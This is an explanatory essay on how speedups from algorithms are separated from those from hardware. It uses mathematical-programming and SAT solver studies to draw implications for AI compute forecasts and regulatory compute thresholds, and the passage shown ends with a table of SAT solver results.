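# Algorithmic progress in solvers, game engines and AI: what it implies for forecasts and compute thresholds

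## How gains from algorithms are separated from gains from hardware

Computers solve problems faster than they used to because both hardware and algorithms have improved. Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from less computation on unchanged hardware, while hardware progress means getting more computation per second or per dollar with unchanged software. Researchers have tried to measure the two separately for programs that plan timetables and supply chains, programs that test logical formulas, chess engines and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

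In AI, separating the two kinds of gains matters because forecasts and laws often rely on compute, the amount of computation used for a task. For an AI model, this usually means the total used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute, for the models that use the most of it, grows about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency improves roughly twofold to sixfold a year. These rates are close enough that neither can be ignored. If better algorithms can replace compute on that scale, forecasts based on compute alone will predict new capabilities too late, and laws that classify models by compute will miss some of the models they were meant to cover. Such laws use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a model or its developer takes on extra legal duties. The threshold is a proxy for capability, so it works only as long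 as a given capability keeps needing about the same compute.

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A FLOP count measures the amount of computation, not its speed. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^25 FLOP. Chips twice as fast would perform the same 10^25 FLOP in about six days. In mid-2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, listed the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

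Moore's law, often used as shorthand for hardware progress, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. That is a factor of 32 in ten years and about 1,000 in twenty, but software does not necessarily speed up by the same factor. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the same old optimisation software on a Pentium III from around 2000 and on a recent desktop processor. It ran only about 20 times faster on the newer chip, partly because the old code could use just one of its eight cores. Using the factor of 1,000 would therefore greatly overstate the contribution of hardware, at least for that software.

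### The crossed experiment

The direct way to separate the two kinds of progress is to take an old program and a new one, an old machine and a new one, and run each program on each machine. This gives four running times for the same problem. The speedup between any two of them is the old running time divided by the new. Here is an invented case:

| | Old machine | New machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
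| Old program | 10,000 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| New program | 500 seconds | 10 seconds |

The new program on the new machine runs 1,000 times as fast as the old program on the old machine. The algorithm's contribution depends on which machine is used for the comparison. The new program is 20 times as fast as the old one on the old machine and 100 times as fast on the new machine. The hardware's contribution likewise depends on the program, because the new machine speeds up the old program by a factor of 10 and the new program by a factor of 50.

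The same factor of 1,000 can therefore be split in two ways. If the machine changes first, hardware contributes a factor of 10 and the algorithm a factor of 100; if the program changes first, the algorithm contributes 20 and hardware 50. The four numbers don't make either order more correct, but an analyst cannot mix the two. Multiplying the larger algorithmic gain by the larger hardware gain (100 × 50) gives 5,000, which is five times the observed gain.

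This also happens with real software, because programmers write for the machines they have. Koch and colleagues list features of newer processors that old code cannot use fully or at all: instructions added after it was compiled, parallel cores that require a redesign of the algorithm, and memory beyond the four gigabytes that a 32-bit program can address. A new program built around those features loses much of its advantage on an old machine.

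Problem size has a similar effect. Suppose an old sorting method takes about n² steps for a list of n items and a new one takes about n log₂ n. The new method needs 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and 50,000 times fewer for a million. Since people use faster machines to solve bigger problems, better hardware makes the new algorithm's advantage appear larger. Some gains in training language models also seem to grow with scale.

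Experiments that run both old and new software on both old and new hardware are rare because the old and new parts are often incompatible. Koch and colleagues found that the newest solvers would not run on the old 32-bit computers. They timed old and new solvers on the new machine, and separately timed old software on both machines. This covers three of the four combinations, enough to measure the gain from hardware using old software, then the gain from software on the new machine. Without timings for new solvers on the old machine, they could not test whether the order mattered.

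In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested all four combinations of old and new solvers on old and new machines. These solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Out of 200 problems, switching from old solvers to new ones increased the number solved within a time limit by about 41 on a 1999 machine and about 111 on a 2019 machine. They write that the two kinds of progress "cannot be separated entirely", and the counts support this.

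When researchers can't run the old system under the same conditions as the new one, they sometimes estimate algorithmic progress as the gain left over after removing other causes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts with the falling price of using AI models of a given ability. It includes only models whose weights anyone can download, because competition leaves their sellers little room to lower prices by cutting margins. It then divides the price decline by the decline in hardware prices. This leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which the paper attributes to algorithmic progress. That is reasonable, but the remainder also includes any other cause of lower prices that the calculation leaves out.

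### Shares on a logarithmic scale

Readers of these studies usually want one number: what percentage of the progress came from algorithms? The trouble is that speedups multiply, while percentages have to add up. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If A is the algorithmic speedup and H is the hardware speedup, the total is A × H, its logarithm is ln A + ln H, and the share of algorithms is

ln A / (ln A + ln H).

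If algorithms give a speedup of A = 100 and hardware gives H = 10, then ln A is 4.61, ln H is 2.30, and the algorithms' share is 4.61 / 6.91, or 67 per cent. Counting doublings gives the same result, because the combined speedup of 1,000 is about ten doublings and algorithms supplied about 6.6 of them.

A log share of 67 per cent means that the new algorithm accounts for 67 per cent of the doublings in speed. It does not measure how much of the speedup would have been lost without the new algorithm. That loss would have been 99 per cent, because the speedup would have been 10 instead of 1,000.

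*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same arithmetic to divide up the algorithmic gains. It estimates that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, made training about 7 times more efficient, out of a total algorithmic gain of around 20,000 times over nine years. On a log scale, the transformer accounts for about 20 per cent of the total (log 7 divided by log 20,000).

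The share the formula gives to algorithms still depends on the order of the changes. In the invented table, changing the machine first gives algorithms 67 per cent (A = 100, H = 10), and changing the program first gives them 43 per cent (A = 20, H = 50). One solution is to average over the possible orders, which here gives 55 per cent. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value, and Ho and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the improvement of language models between algorithms and scale. This is a fair way to split a joint product, but it is still a convention. When the two orders give shares as far apart as 43 and 67 per cent, the gap is worth reporting along with the average.

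### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Most AI researchers who study algorithmic progress count FLOP instead of seconds. A training run takes the same number of operations on a slow chip as on a fast one, so researchers can compare old and new methods without the hardware affecting the result. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that their FLOP counts leave out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping the chips busier, although these software improvements also save time and money.

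The measured gain can depend heavily on the unit. Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold saving in the FLOP needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy. Entrants in a public contest with the same accuracy target cut the cost by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The dollar figure fell further because it also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the hardware.

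With compute as the unit, there are two ways to describe a better method: it reaches the old performance with less compute, or it reaches a higher performance with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. The compute-equivalent gain connects them. It is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who applied it to improvements made after a model's main training, calculate it like this:

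1. Train a model with the old method, using compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance with the new method, again at compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a new method scores 70 per cent on a test with 10^22 FLOP, and the old method would need 5×10^22 FLOP to match it. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 5. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has a gain of 2.

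The third step is the weak point. C′ belongs to a training run that usually nobody has carried out, since there is little reason to do an expensive run with an outdated method. Researchers instead extrapolate from smaller runs or settle for a lower bound, as Davidson and colleagues often did. When a small model with access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times more compute, they recorded a gain of more than 20. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra training compute tends to help on many tasks at once.

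Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. A model trained today with 10^22 FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as those of the reference date, has an effective compute of 5×10^22 FLOP. In an early estimate, Hernandez and Brown found that the effective compute of the largest AI training runs grew about 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the roughly 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured over the same years. They rightly called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, because the efficiency gain came from a single image-recognition task and the compute growth came from the largest experiments of any kind.

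More recently, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. Investment has no counterpart in the crossed experiment, which only swaps one machine for another, and including it changes the share of the gain credited to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply 73 per cent of the combined yearly gain from algorithms and hardware, but 45 per cent once investment is included.

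"Algorithmic progress" also covers more in AI than in the older fields. A solver's algorithmic gains come from better methods for the same problem. A language model can reach the same ability with less compute because its developers found better training text, and the usual estimates include that gain. One researcher, giving a personal view in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, suspects that better data accounts for most of what is called algorithmic progress, and therefore considers the term a bit of a misnomer.

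### Choices that move every result

Even a well-run comparison depends on decisions that the researcher makes before any program starts. Four of them come up in every field.

The choice of which problems to include is probably the least visible choice in these comparisons. Koch and colleagues observe that a study's measured speedup grows as it excludes more "easy" problems, since a problem that the old program finished in a second leaves little to improve. Benchmark collections lean towards hard problems anyway, because people rarely submit one that the software solved at the first attempt. Developers then tune their new programs on those same public collections. People also tend to write only the kinds of problem that current software can handle, which biases results in the other direction. Studies can also be selective about which fields they cover. Hernandez and Brown measured only tasks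 that had attracted heavy investment and on which everyone agreed that progress had been large.

Researchers also set a time limit, such as an hour or a day, after which they stop a program. If the old program would have needed 100,000 seconds, the new one takes 10, and the limit is 1,000, the recorded speedup is 100 when the true one is 10,000. The limit therefore makes old software look faster than it is, because old software reaches it more often.

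The choice of how to count unsolved problems can affect the measured speedup more than the other choices do. A researcher can leave them out, count them as taking the full time limit, or penalize them by counting a multiple of that limit. Koch and colleagues tried several combinations of time limit and penalty on one set of problems, using the same solvers and machine throughout. With a one-hour limit and no penalty, the new solvers were 37 times faster than the old ones. Raising the limit to 24 hours increased the speedup to 335 times, and also counting each failure as a hundred times the limit increased it to 8,125 times. They advise reporting two results separately, which seems right: the speedup on problems that both generations can solve, and the number of problems that only the new generation can solve.

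The last decision is which old program to use as the baseline. On a single problem, the best and worst commercial solvers of the same year could differ in speed by a factor of 1,000, so a study that used a weak one would overstate progress. Koch and colleagues guard against this by using the fastest old solver for each problem. In AI the baseline is harder to define. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. But AlexNet's original training ran for 90 passes through the data and had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30.

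The choice of baseline can determine whether a study finds any progress at all. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) consider a series of transformer models that share the same improved design, each trained with more compute than the last. The compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, grows by about 63 per cent a year because the gap between the two designs widens as compute increases. The gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2.

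## Linear and mixed-integer programming solvers

The most quoted figure for algorithmic progress, a 43,000-fold speedup in fifteen years, comes from software that solves linear and mixed-integer programs. Companies use this software to plan production, transport and staffing. A linear program is the problem of finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum, such as total profit, while keeping other weighted sums within set limits.

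Suppose a workshop makes desks, which earn $500 each, and shelves, which earn $400. A desk needs 6 hours of cutting and 1 hour of finishing. A shelf needs 4 hours of cutting and 2 of finishing. The workshop has 24 hours for cutting and 6 for finishing. With x desks, y shelves and profit in hundreds of dollars, the problem is:

maximize 5x + 4y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

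If fractions are allowed, the best plan is 3 desks and 1.5 shelves, for $2,100, but half a shelf can't be sold. A mixed-integer program requires some or all of the variables to be whole numbers, and the best plan is then 4 desks and no shelves, for $2,000. Rounding the fractional plan doesn't give this answer, because 3 desks and 1 shelf earns only $1,900, and 3 desks and 2 shelves takes 26 hours of cutting, which is more than is available. This example has only two variables, so anyone can check every plan by hand, but real models can have millions of variables.

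### How the solvers work

The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, relies on the fact that if a linear program like this one has a best plan, at least one best plan is at a corner of the region that the limits enclose. The method moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the profit rises. In the workshop it could start at no desks and no shelves, move to 4 desks ($2,000), then to 3 desks and 1.5 shelves ($2,100), and stop there because the next corner, 3 shelves and no desks, earns only $1,200. A variant, the dual simplex method, starts from a plan whose profit is too high because it breaks some limits, and repairs it. This is useful when the solver has just added a limit to the problem.

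Barrier methods, also called interior-point methods, go through the middle of the region instead of along its edge. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that each step requires solving a system of linear equations, which is usually the part that takes the most computation. Since neither approach is best on every problem, most commercial solvers include both and choose or switch between them.

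For whole-number problems, solvers use branch-and-bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and finds that the best plan has 1.5 shelves. It then splits the problem into a branch with at least 2 shelves and a branch with at most 1. With at least 2 shelves, the best plan is 2 desks and 2 shelves, for $1,800. With at most 1, it is 3⅓ desks and 1 shelf, for $2,067, so the solver splits that branch again. The best plan with at most 3 desks makes $1,900, and the best with at least 4 makes $2,000, which is the highest of any whole-number plan. Once the solver has a $2,000 plan, it can discard any branch whose fractional optimum is lower. Even so, the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

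Cutting planes, or cuts, are extra limits that remove fractional plans but no whole-number ones. Adding the cutting limit to twice the finishing limit gives 8x + 8y ≤ 36, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y has to be a whole number, it can't exceed 4. With the limit x + y ≤ 4 added, the simplex method's first answer is 4 desks and no shelves, so the solver doesn't have to branch. Cuts can have just as large an effect on real problems. On one supply-chain scheduling model, the 1997 version of the solver CPLEX explored 489,870 branches in 58 minutes. The 2007 version added about 200 cuts and finished in 0.63 seconds with 12 branches.

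Presolve simplifies a problem before the main search by deleting redundant constraints and tightening the others. Without it, the search is sometimes hopeless. For example, suppose the problem is to maximize x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y can be any integers. Branch-and-bound runs forever, because for every value of x it fixes, it can find a fractional y that brings the total to 0.5. Presolve divides the constraint by 2 and rounds the right side down, which gives x + y ≤ 0. A customer's model with only 51 variables had this flaw. The solver had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million branches, and a faster machine would not have helped.

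### The source of the 43,000-fold claim

The claim reached a wide audience in 2010, when the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used it in a report on computing research. The council gave an example it credited to Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The *New York Times* took up the argument the next year. *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), a notice from the University of Washington's computer science department, reports that the newspaper quoted Edward Lazowska, a co-chair of the council's working group, as saying that algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial".

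*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) reports how long three versions of CPLEX took to solve a linear program with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a speedup of about 43,500 times from the first to the last. Robert Bixby, who ran the tests, created CPLEX and later co-founded its competitor Gurobi.

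So the algorithmic factor was measured on fixed hardware, but nobody measured the 82 years. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 81.6 years, so it almost certainly comes from applying a general factor for processor speed to Bixby's timing. A computer from 1988 probably couldn't have held the model in memory. Koch and colleagues note that Bixby's test machine in 1999, with 512 megabytes of memory, could handle at most about 1.7 million variables.

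One model is not enough to show that a gain of this size is typical. Slides by Bixby (2009) give the running times for another planning model, which fell from more than 40 hours with the 1988 version of the solver to 18 minutes with the 1994 version and 12 minutes by 2004. That is a speedup of at least 200 times, nearly all of it in the first six years. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives an average algorithmic speedup of 3,300 times for linear programs between 1988 and 2004, compared with 1,600 times from faster machines. The famous model's algorithmic speedup was 13 times that average.

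On a logarithmic scale, the difference between algorithmic and hardware gains looks smaller. Algorithms account for 61 per cent of the progress in the advisers' figures and 52 per cent in Bixby's averages. *The Age of Optimization* (1994) reached a judgement close to Bixby's averages, calling advances in algorithms "as important as" those in computers over the previous decade in its abstract. Hardware's share is too large in both sets of figures to be called "trivial".

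Repetition has inflated the numbers further. Bixby's two averages multiply to about 5.3 million. Gurobi's blog post *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)* gives the whole five million as the speedup from algorithms alone.

### From 29,000 to six million

In late 2007, Bixby ran a much larger test on mixed-integer programs, using 1,892 models from universities and industry. Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, dating from 1991 to 2007, on identical machines with a time limit of 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the geometric mean speedups of each version over the one before it gave a total speedup of just over 29,000 times. That is almost 15 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 13 months, with no contribution from hardware.

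In 1994 a mature version of the dual simplex method made the solver about 5.5 times faster. In 1998 the developers added as much as they could from some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had mostly ignored, and that single release made the solver more than ten times faster. Some of these ideas, including Ralph Gomory's cutting planes, dated from around 1960. Huang and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Bixby and Edward Rothberg switched off one type of cut at a time. Removing Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest type in the test, hurt performance most. The yearly rate therefore reflects when companies put ideas into products, which can be decades after someone had them.

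The figure of 29,000 also depends heavily on Bixby's chaining of speedups between successive versions. Koch and colleagues cite a study in which Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX on 1,734 models and found an average speedup of only 67.9. If every step in Bixby's chain had used the same models and the same time limit, the intermediate times would cancel out and the product would equal the direct comparison. But each step counted only models that at least one of the two versions could solve, so harder models joined the test as the solvers improved. That probably explains most of the gap. Lodi's figure understates the speedup, because the 1991 version solved only 15 per cent of the models within the time limit and the limit hides how slow it was on the rest. I would not treat either number as the definitive speedup of mixed-integer solvers.

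In 2009 tests, Gurobi's first release was about as fast as the 2007 version of CPLEX, so Bixby extended the estimate by multiplying the 29,000 by Gurobi's gains since that release. This gave roughly 470,000 by 2012 and 1.3 million by 2017. Bixby's most recent total, shown in Grötschel (2024), is about 6.4 million for 1991 to 2023.

Two other popular figures fit into this series. A blog post, *Algorithms outpace Moore's law for AI* (2018), cites Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT as estimating that algorithms made mixed-integer solvers 580,000 times faster between 1991 and 2013, while the peak speed of supercomputers rose 320,000-fold. Since 580,000 is exactly 20 times 29,000, it looks like Bixby's chain with a later multiplier. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (Mazumder and Radchenko, 2016) cites an estimate of 780,000 for 1991 to 2015, again excluding hardware, which also falls between Bixby's totals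 for 2012 and 2017. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence because they probably share most of their data. The blog post also calls the hardware gain "meager", although on a logarithmic scale Bertsimas's figures attribute about 51% of the combined progress to algorithms and 49% to hardware.

The supercomputer figure is a poor match for solvers, since few people run them on such machines. According to Bixby's slides, 2017 software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 machine. This factor was presumably calculated rather than measured, as modern solvers don't run on computers that old. With an algorithmic gain of 1.3 million, it implies a hardware gain of about 4,300, far below 320,000.

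### Twenty years of solvers on one machine

Koch and colleagues compared solvers from several vendors, dating from around 2001 and around 2020. The old group consisted of CPLEX 7.0, Xpress 14.10 and, for linear programs only, MOSEK 3.2. The new group consisted of CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, with MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 for linear programs. For each instance (a single problem in a benchmark collection), they took the fastest time in each group. They treated these times as the results of a single "virtual best" solver for each group. Comparing the two measures the progress of the whole field, so a company that only catches up with its competitors does not affect the result.

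Koch and colleagues' hardware factor of 20 comes from two small tests comparing an 870 MHz Pentium III with a 3.6 GHz Intel i7. On 33 linear programs, the old barrier code ran 21 times faster on the new chip, with a range from 16 to 47. The other test ran 16 network-flow problems on a part of CPLEX that had hardly changed in twenty years. The average time was 1,146 seconds on the old chip and 56 on the new one. The 2019 version of CPLEX also took 56 seconds, which rules out a hidden software gain. When they kept all the cores of the new chip busy, the average rose to 121 seconds, which would cut the hardware factor to about 9.

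They then ran both groups on the i7 with a limit of 24 hours. Both could solve 56 of 60 linear programs, and the new group was about 9 times faster on them. Both could solve 105 of 339 mixed-integer programs, and the new group was about 50 times faster on those, a gain of 22 per cent a year. Multiplying by the hardware factor of 20 gives a total speedup of about 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for mixed-integer programs. By the log-share formula, algorithms account for 42 per cent of the progress for linear programs (ln 9 divided by ln 180) and 57 per cent for mixed-integer programs (ln 50 divided by ln 1,000).

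| Problems | Period | Algorithms | Hardware | Algorithms' log share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,000× | 1,000× | 61% |
| Linear programs, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 1,600× | 52% |
| Mixed-integer programs, Bertsimas's figures | 1991–2013 | 580,000× | 320,000× | 51% |
| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9× | 20× | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50× | 20× | 57% |

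The speedups in the table differ by a factor of more than 60,000, but the shares all lie between 42 and 61 per cent. Some of that consistency is luck, since the hardware column mixes desktop chips with supercomputers. Still, none of these studies supports the idea that hardware contributed little.

The table also suggests that progress in linear programming solvers slowed. A 3,300-fold gain in sixteen years is a doubling about every 16 months, while a 9-fold gain in about twenty years is a doubling about every six years. The two studies used different problems and baselines, so the comparison is rough, but Bixby also wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms for linear programs had essentially not improved since 2004.

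The experiment by Koch and colleagues overstates algorithmic progress in one way and understates it in another. Any benefit the new solvers get from the chip's extra cores counts as algorithmic progress, although it requires newer hardware as well as newer code. But the factor of 50 covers only the minority of problems that the old solvers could finish.

Speedups also vary widely around the average, so a single example can make progress look dramatic or modest. Koch and colleagues list nine mixed-integer instances that they ran with old software on the Pentium III and new software on the i7. The combined speedup was 33 on one instance and 43,725 on another, where the old solver needed 28,354 branches and the new solver needed one.

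### From unsolved to easy

MIPLIB 2017, a public collection of mixed-integer problems, has a benchmark set of 240 instances. On 149 of them, or 62 per cent, none of the old solvers finished within 24 hours, even on the modern chip. The new solvers needed 104 seconds on average. They finished 123 of the 149 in under ten minutes and all but two in under an hour.

The day is only the time limit at which Koch and colleagues stopped the runs, so they do not divide it by 104 seconds and report a speedup of 830. The same problem affects any average that includes these instances, and a researcher who can choose the limit and the instances can produce almost any speedup. When nearly two-thirds of the old times are at the limit, making the limit 24 times longer multiplies the average speedup by about 24 to the power of two-thirds, or roughly 8, without any change in the software. That accounts for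 most of the jump from 37 to 335 between their one-hour and 24-hour limits.

Among all the problems that companies would like to solve, the share that moved from impossible to possible could also be quite different from 62 per cent. To enter the benchmark set, an instance had to be solvable within four hours by at least one solver of the time, and it had to take at least ten seconds for half of them. The set therefore contains few problems that new solvers cannot solve or that were trivial for old ones.

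Koch and colleagues describe a typical life cycle for a problem instance. At first no solver can finish it, and when one finally does, the reason is almost always a better algorithm. Better algorithms and faster machines then steadily reduce the running time. Once the instance is easy, better algorithms help little, and most further gains come from hardware.

When a linear program with 29 million variables appeared in January 2008, no solver could handle it. In April 2009 Christian Bliek solved it with CPLEX in 139 days, at 56 hours per step. About ten years later, a machine with 88 cores and modern software solved it in 16.5 hours, which was 200 times faster. A study could measure this speedup from 2009 but not from 2008, when there was no solution time to compare against.

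Faster machines probably could not have done the same for many of the 149 instances. The old solvers needed between 2 and 24 hours on only 14 instances, so giving them twelve times as long added very little. Brute force does sometimes work. Huang and colleagues mention a project that used up to 80,000 processor cores to solve 14 previously unsolved instances. But that is a lot of hardware for 14 problems, and five instances from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote.

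Better algorithms also somewhat reduce the benefit of new hardware. They mostly reduce the number of branches, while new chips mostly offer more cores, which help by exploring many branches at once. The old solvers solved 2 of the 339 mixed-integer instances without branching, and the new ones solved 25. Extra cores help much less on such instances.

### Linear programs on graphics processors

As far as Koch and colleagues knew in 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models. GPUs work best when applying the same simple operation to thousands of numbers at once. The simplex method works through its steps in sequence, and both it and the barrier method depend on solving systems of equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. GPUs are inefficient at solving such systems.

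First-order methods avoid those systems of equations. For the problem of minimizing c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, the basic version of one such method, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, repeats two updates:

x′ = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))

y′ = y + σ(b − A(2x′ − x))

Here x is the plan, y holds a weight for each constraint, and τ and σ set the step sizes. The first line moves the plan to reduce the objective, with the constraints weighted by the current y. The second adjusts the weight of every constraint that the plan fails to meet, based on an estimate of where the plan is heading. The only heavy computation is multiplying by the matrix A and its transpose Aᵀ, which a GPU can spread over thousands of cores. The method takes many more steps than a barrier method, but each step takes little computation.

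Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang built a GPU solver, cuPDLP, on this method in 2023. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) then improved the algorithm in *cuPDLPx* and ran both versions on the same Nvidia H100 chip. On 49 linear programs from a standard benchmark, with presolve and moderate accuracy, the average time fell from 48.8 to 7.1 seconds, and the number solved rose from 46 to 49. At high accuracy, the average time fell from 187 to 34 seconds. Rewriting the program in a faster language added about 20 per cent, but most of the gain came from changes to the algorithm. One of these changes was to drop a search for the best step size, which had to run in sequence and so couldn't use the GPU's parallelism.

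A gain of five to seven times in two years is close to what Koch and colleagues found for linear programs over two decades. But the gain partly reflects the rapid early progress of a young solver, and it comes from comparing one GPU solver with another, not with the best conventional software. Huang and colleagues report that an earlier GPU solver of this family had clear advantages over simplex and barrier methods on extremely large linear programs, but they warn that GPU solvers generally reach only limited precision.

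It is hard to divide the credit here between hardware and algorithms. Simplex code gains little from a GPU, so running the old software on the new chip would show almost no hardware progress. Yet GPUs are much of the reason the first-order method has become attractive. Companies changed course quickly. In 2023 Gurobi explained publicly why GPUs did not suit its solvers, but by 2025 it had a GPU mode, which Lu and colleagues included in their tests.

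Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University maintains the main public rankings, which still test solvers on conventional processors. In the results that Huang and colleagues cite, COPT and OptVerse, which are from Chinese companies, hold the top two places on both linear-programming lists, and with Huawei's TAYLOR they hold the top three on MIPLIB 2017. The rankings are incomplete because vendors can withdraw their solvers, as Alibaba did with MindOpt in December 2024.

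GPUs have changed mixed-integer programming much less. Each branch of the search can require a different computation, but a GPU works best when all its cores carry out the same instruction. GPUs can speed up some of the large linear programs solved during the search, but the search itself still runs mainly on CPUs.

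## SAT solvers

Unlike the studies of linear and mixed-integer solvers, the experiment by Fichte and colleagues on SAT solvers covers all four combinations of old and new. A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or", and a solution has to make every clause true. Here is one with three clauses:

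(a or b), (not a or c), (not b or not c)

Making a and c true and b false satisfies all three clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. The only other solution is b true with a and c false. Adding the clauses (a or c) and (b or not c) would rule out both solutions and make the formula unsatisfiable.

A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so trying them all is hopeless even for 100 variables, and formulas from industry can have tens of thousands of variables. In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that a method that solved every formula quickly would also give a fast method for a large family of other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method. SAT solvers use methods that are often fast on the formulas people care about, such as those used to check chip designs and software.

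### From backtracking to clause learning

Early solvers used a backtracking search called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it around 1960. It works like this:

1. Guess a value for one variable.
2. Look for clauses in which everything is false except one variable that has no value yet, and give that variable the value that makes the clause true. Repeat until nothing more follows. This step is called unit propagation.
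3. If a clause has become false, go back to the latest guess and try the other value. If both values have failed, go back to the guess before it.
4. Otherwise, guess another variable, until every clause is true or both values of the first guess have failed.

In the three-clause formula, guessing that a is true forces c to be true, which forces b to be false, so the search needs only one guess.

The weakness of DPLL is that it repeats its mistakes. Suppose a larger formula includes these four clauses:

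(not a or not b or c), (not a or not b or not c), (not a or b or d), (not a or b or not d)

Together, these clauses mean that a must be false. If a and b are both true, the first two clauses require c to be both true and false. If a is true and b is false, the last two require the same of d. Suppose the solver guesses that a is true, then guesses twenty unrelated variables, and only then reaches b. Both values of b fail, so the solver changes the twentieth unrelated variable and fails in the same two ways. It could try all 2²⁰ combinations of the unrelated variables, about a million, before it reconsiders a.

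Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) avoids this by working out which guesses caused each failure. The clash over c depends only on a and b, so the solver adds a new clause, (not a or not b), and jumps back to the guess about a. The new clause forces b to be false, which leads to the clash over d. From that clash the solver derives that a must be false, after two failures instead of about two million.

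The solver Grasp introduced this design in 1996, and Chaff made it much faster in 2001. Chaff sped up unit propagation with watched literals. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its entries are false, so the solver watches two entries that are not false and ignores the rest. In a clause with 100 entries, it can assign the other 98 without checking the clause. When a watched entry becomes false, the solver looks for another to watch. It doesn't have to update the watched entries when it backtracks. Chaff also chose its guesses from variables involved in recent conflicts.

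CDCL solvers also restart frequently, dropping all their current guesses but keeping the learned clauses. This helps them escape an unlucky early guess. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) reports that the new solvers handled some chip-verification problems up to a hundred times faster than any other approach.

### The Time Leap Challenge

Fichte and colleagues ran three old solvers and three new ones on two machines, an old one with a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a new one from 2019 with Xeon processors. They chose 200 instances and gave each solver 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per instance.

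The 2020 version of the experiment did not check whether the solvers' answers were right, but a corrected version by Fichte and colleagues, last updated in February 2021, did. The corrected version dropped Grasp because a bug in the code that reads the formula made its results unpredictable. It also dropped zChaff, a version of Chaff, for giving nine wrong answers. Two solvers from 2003, Jerusat and Forklift, replaced them. The corrected version also ran the new machine at a lower clock speed. The table gives the number of instances solved in each version.

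| Solver | 2020 version, 1999 machine | 2020 version, 2019 machine | Corrected, 1999 machine | Corrected, 2019 machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | – | – |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | – | – |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 43 | 96 |
| Jerusat (2003) | – | – | 38 | 71 |
| Forklift (2003) | – | – | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 105 | 188 |
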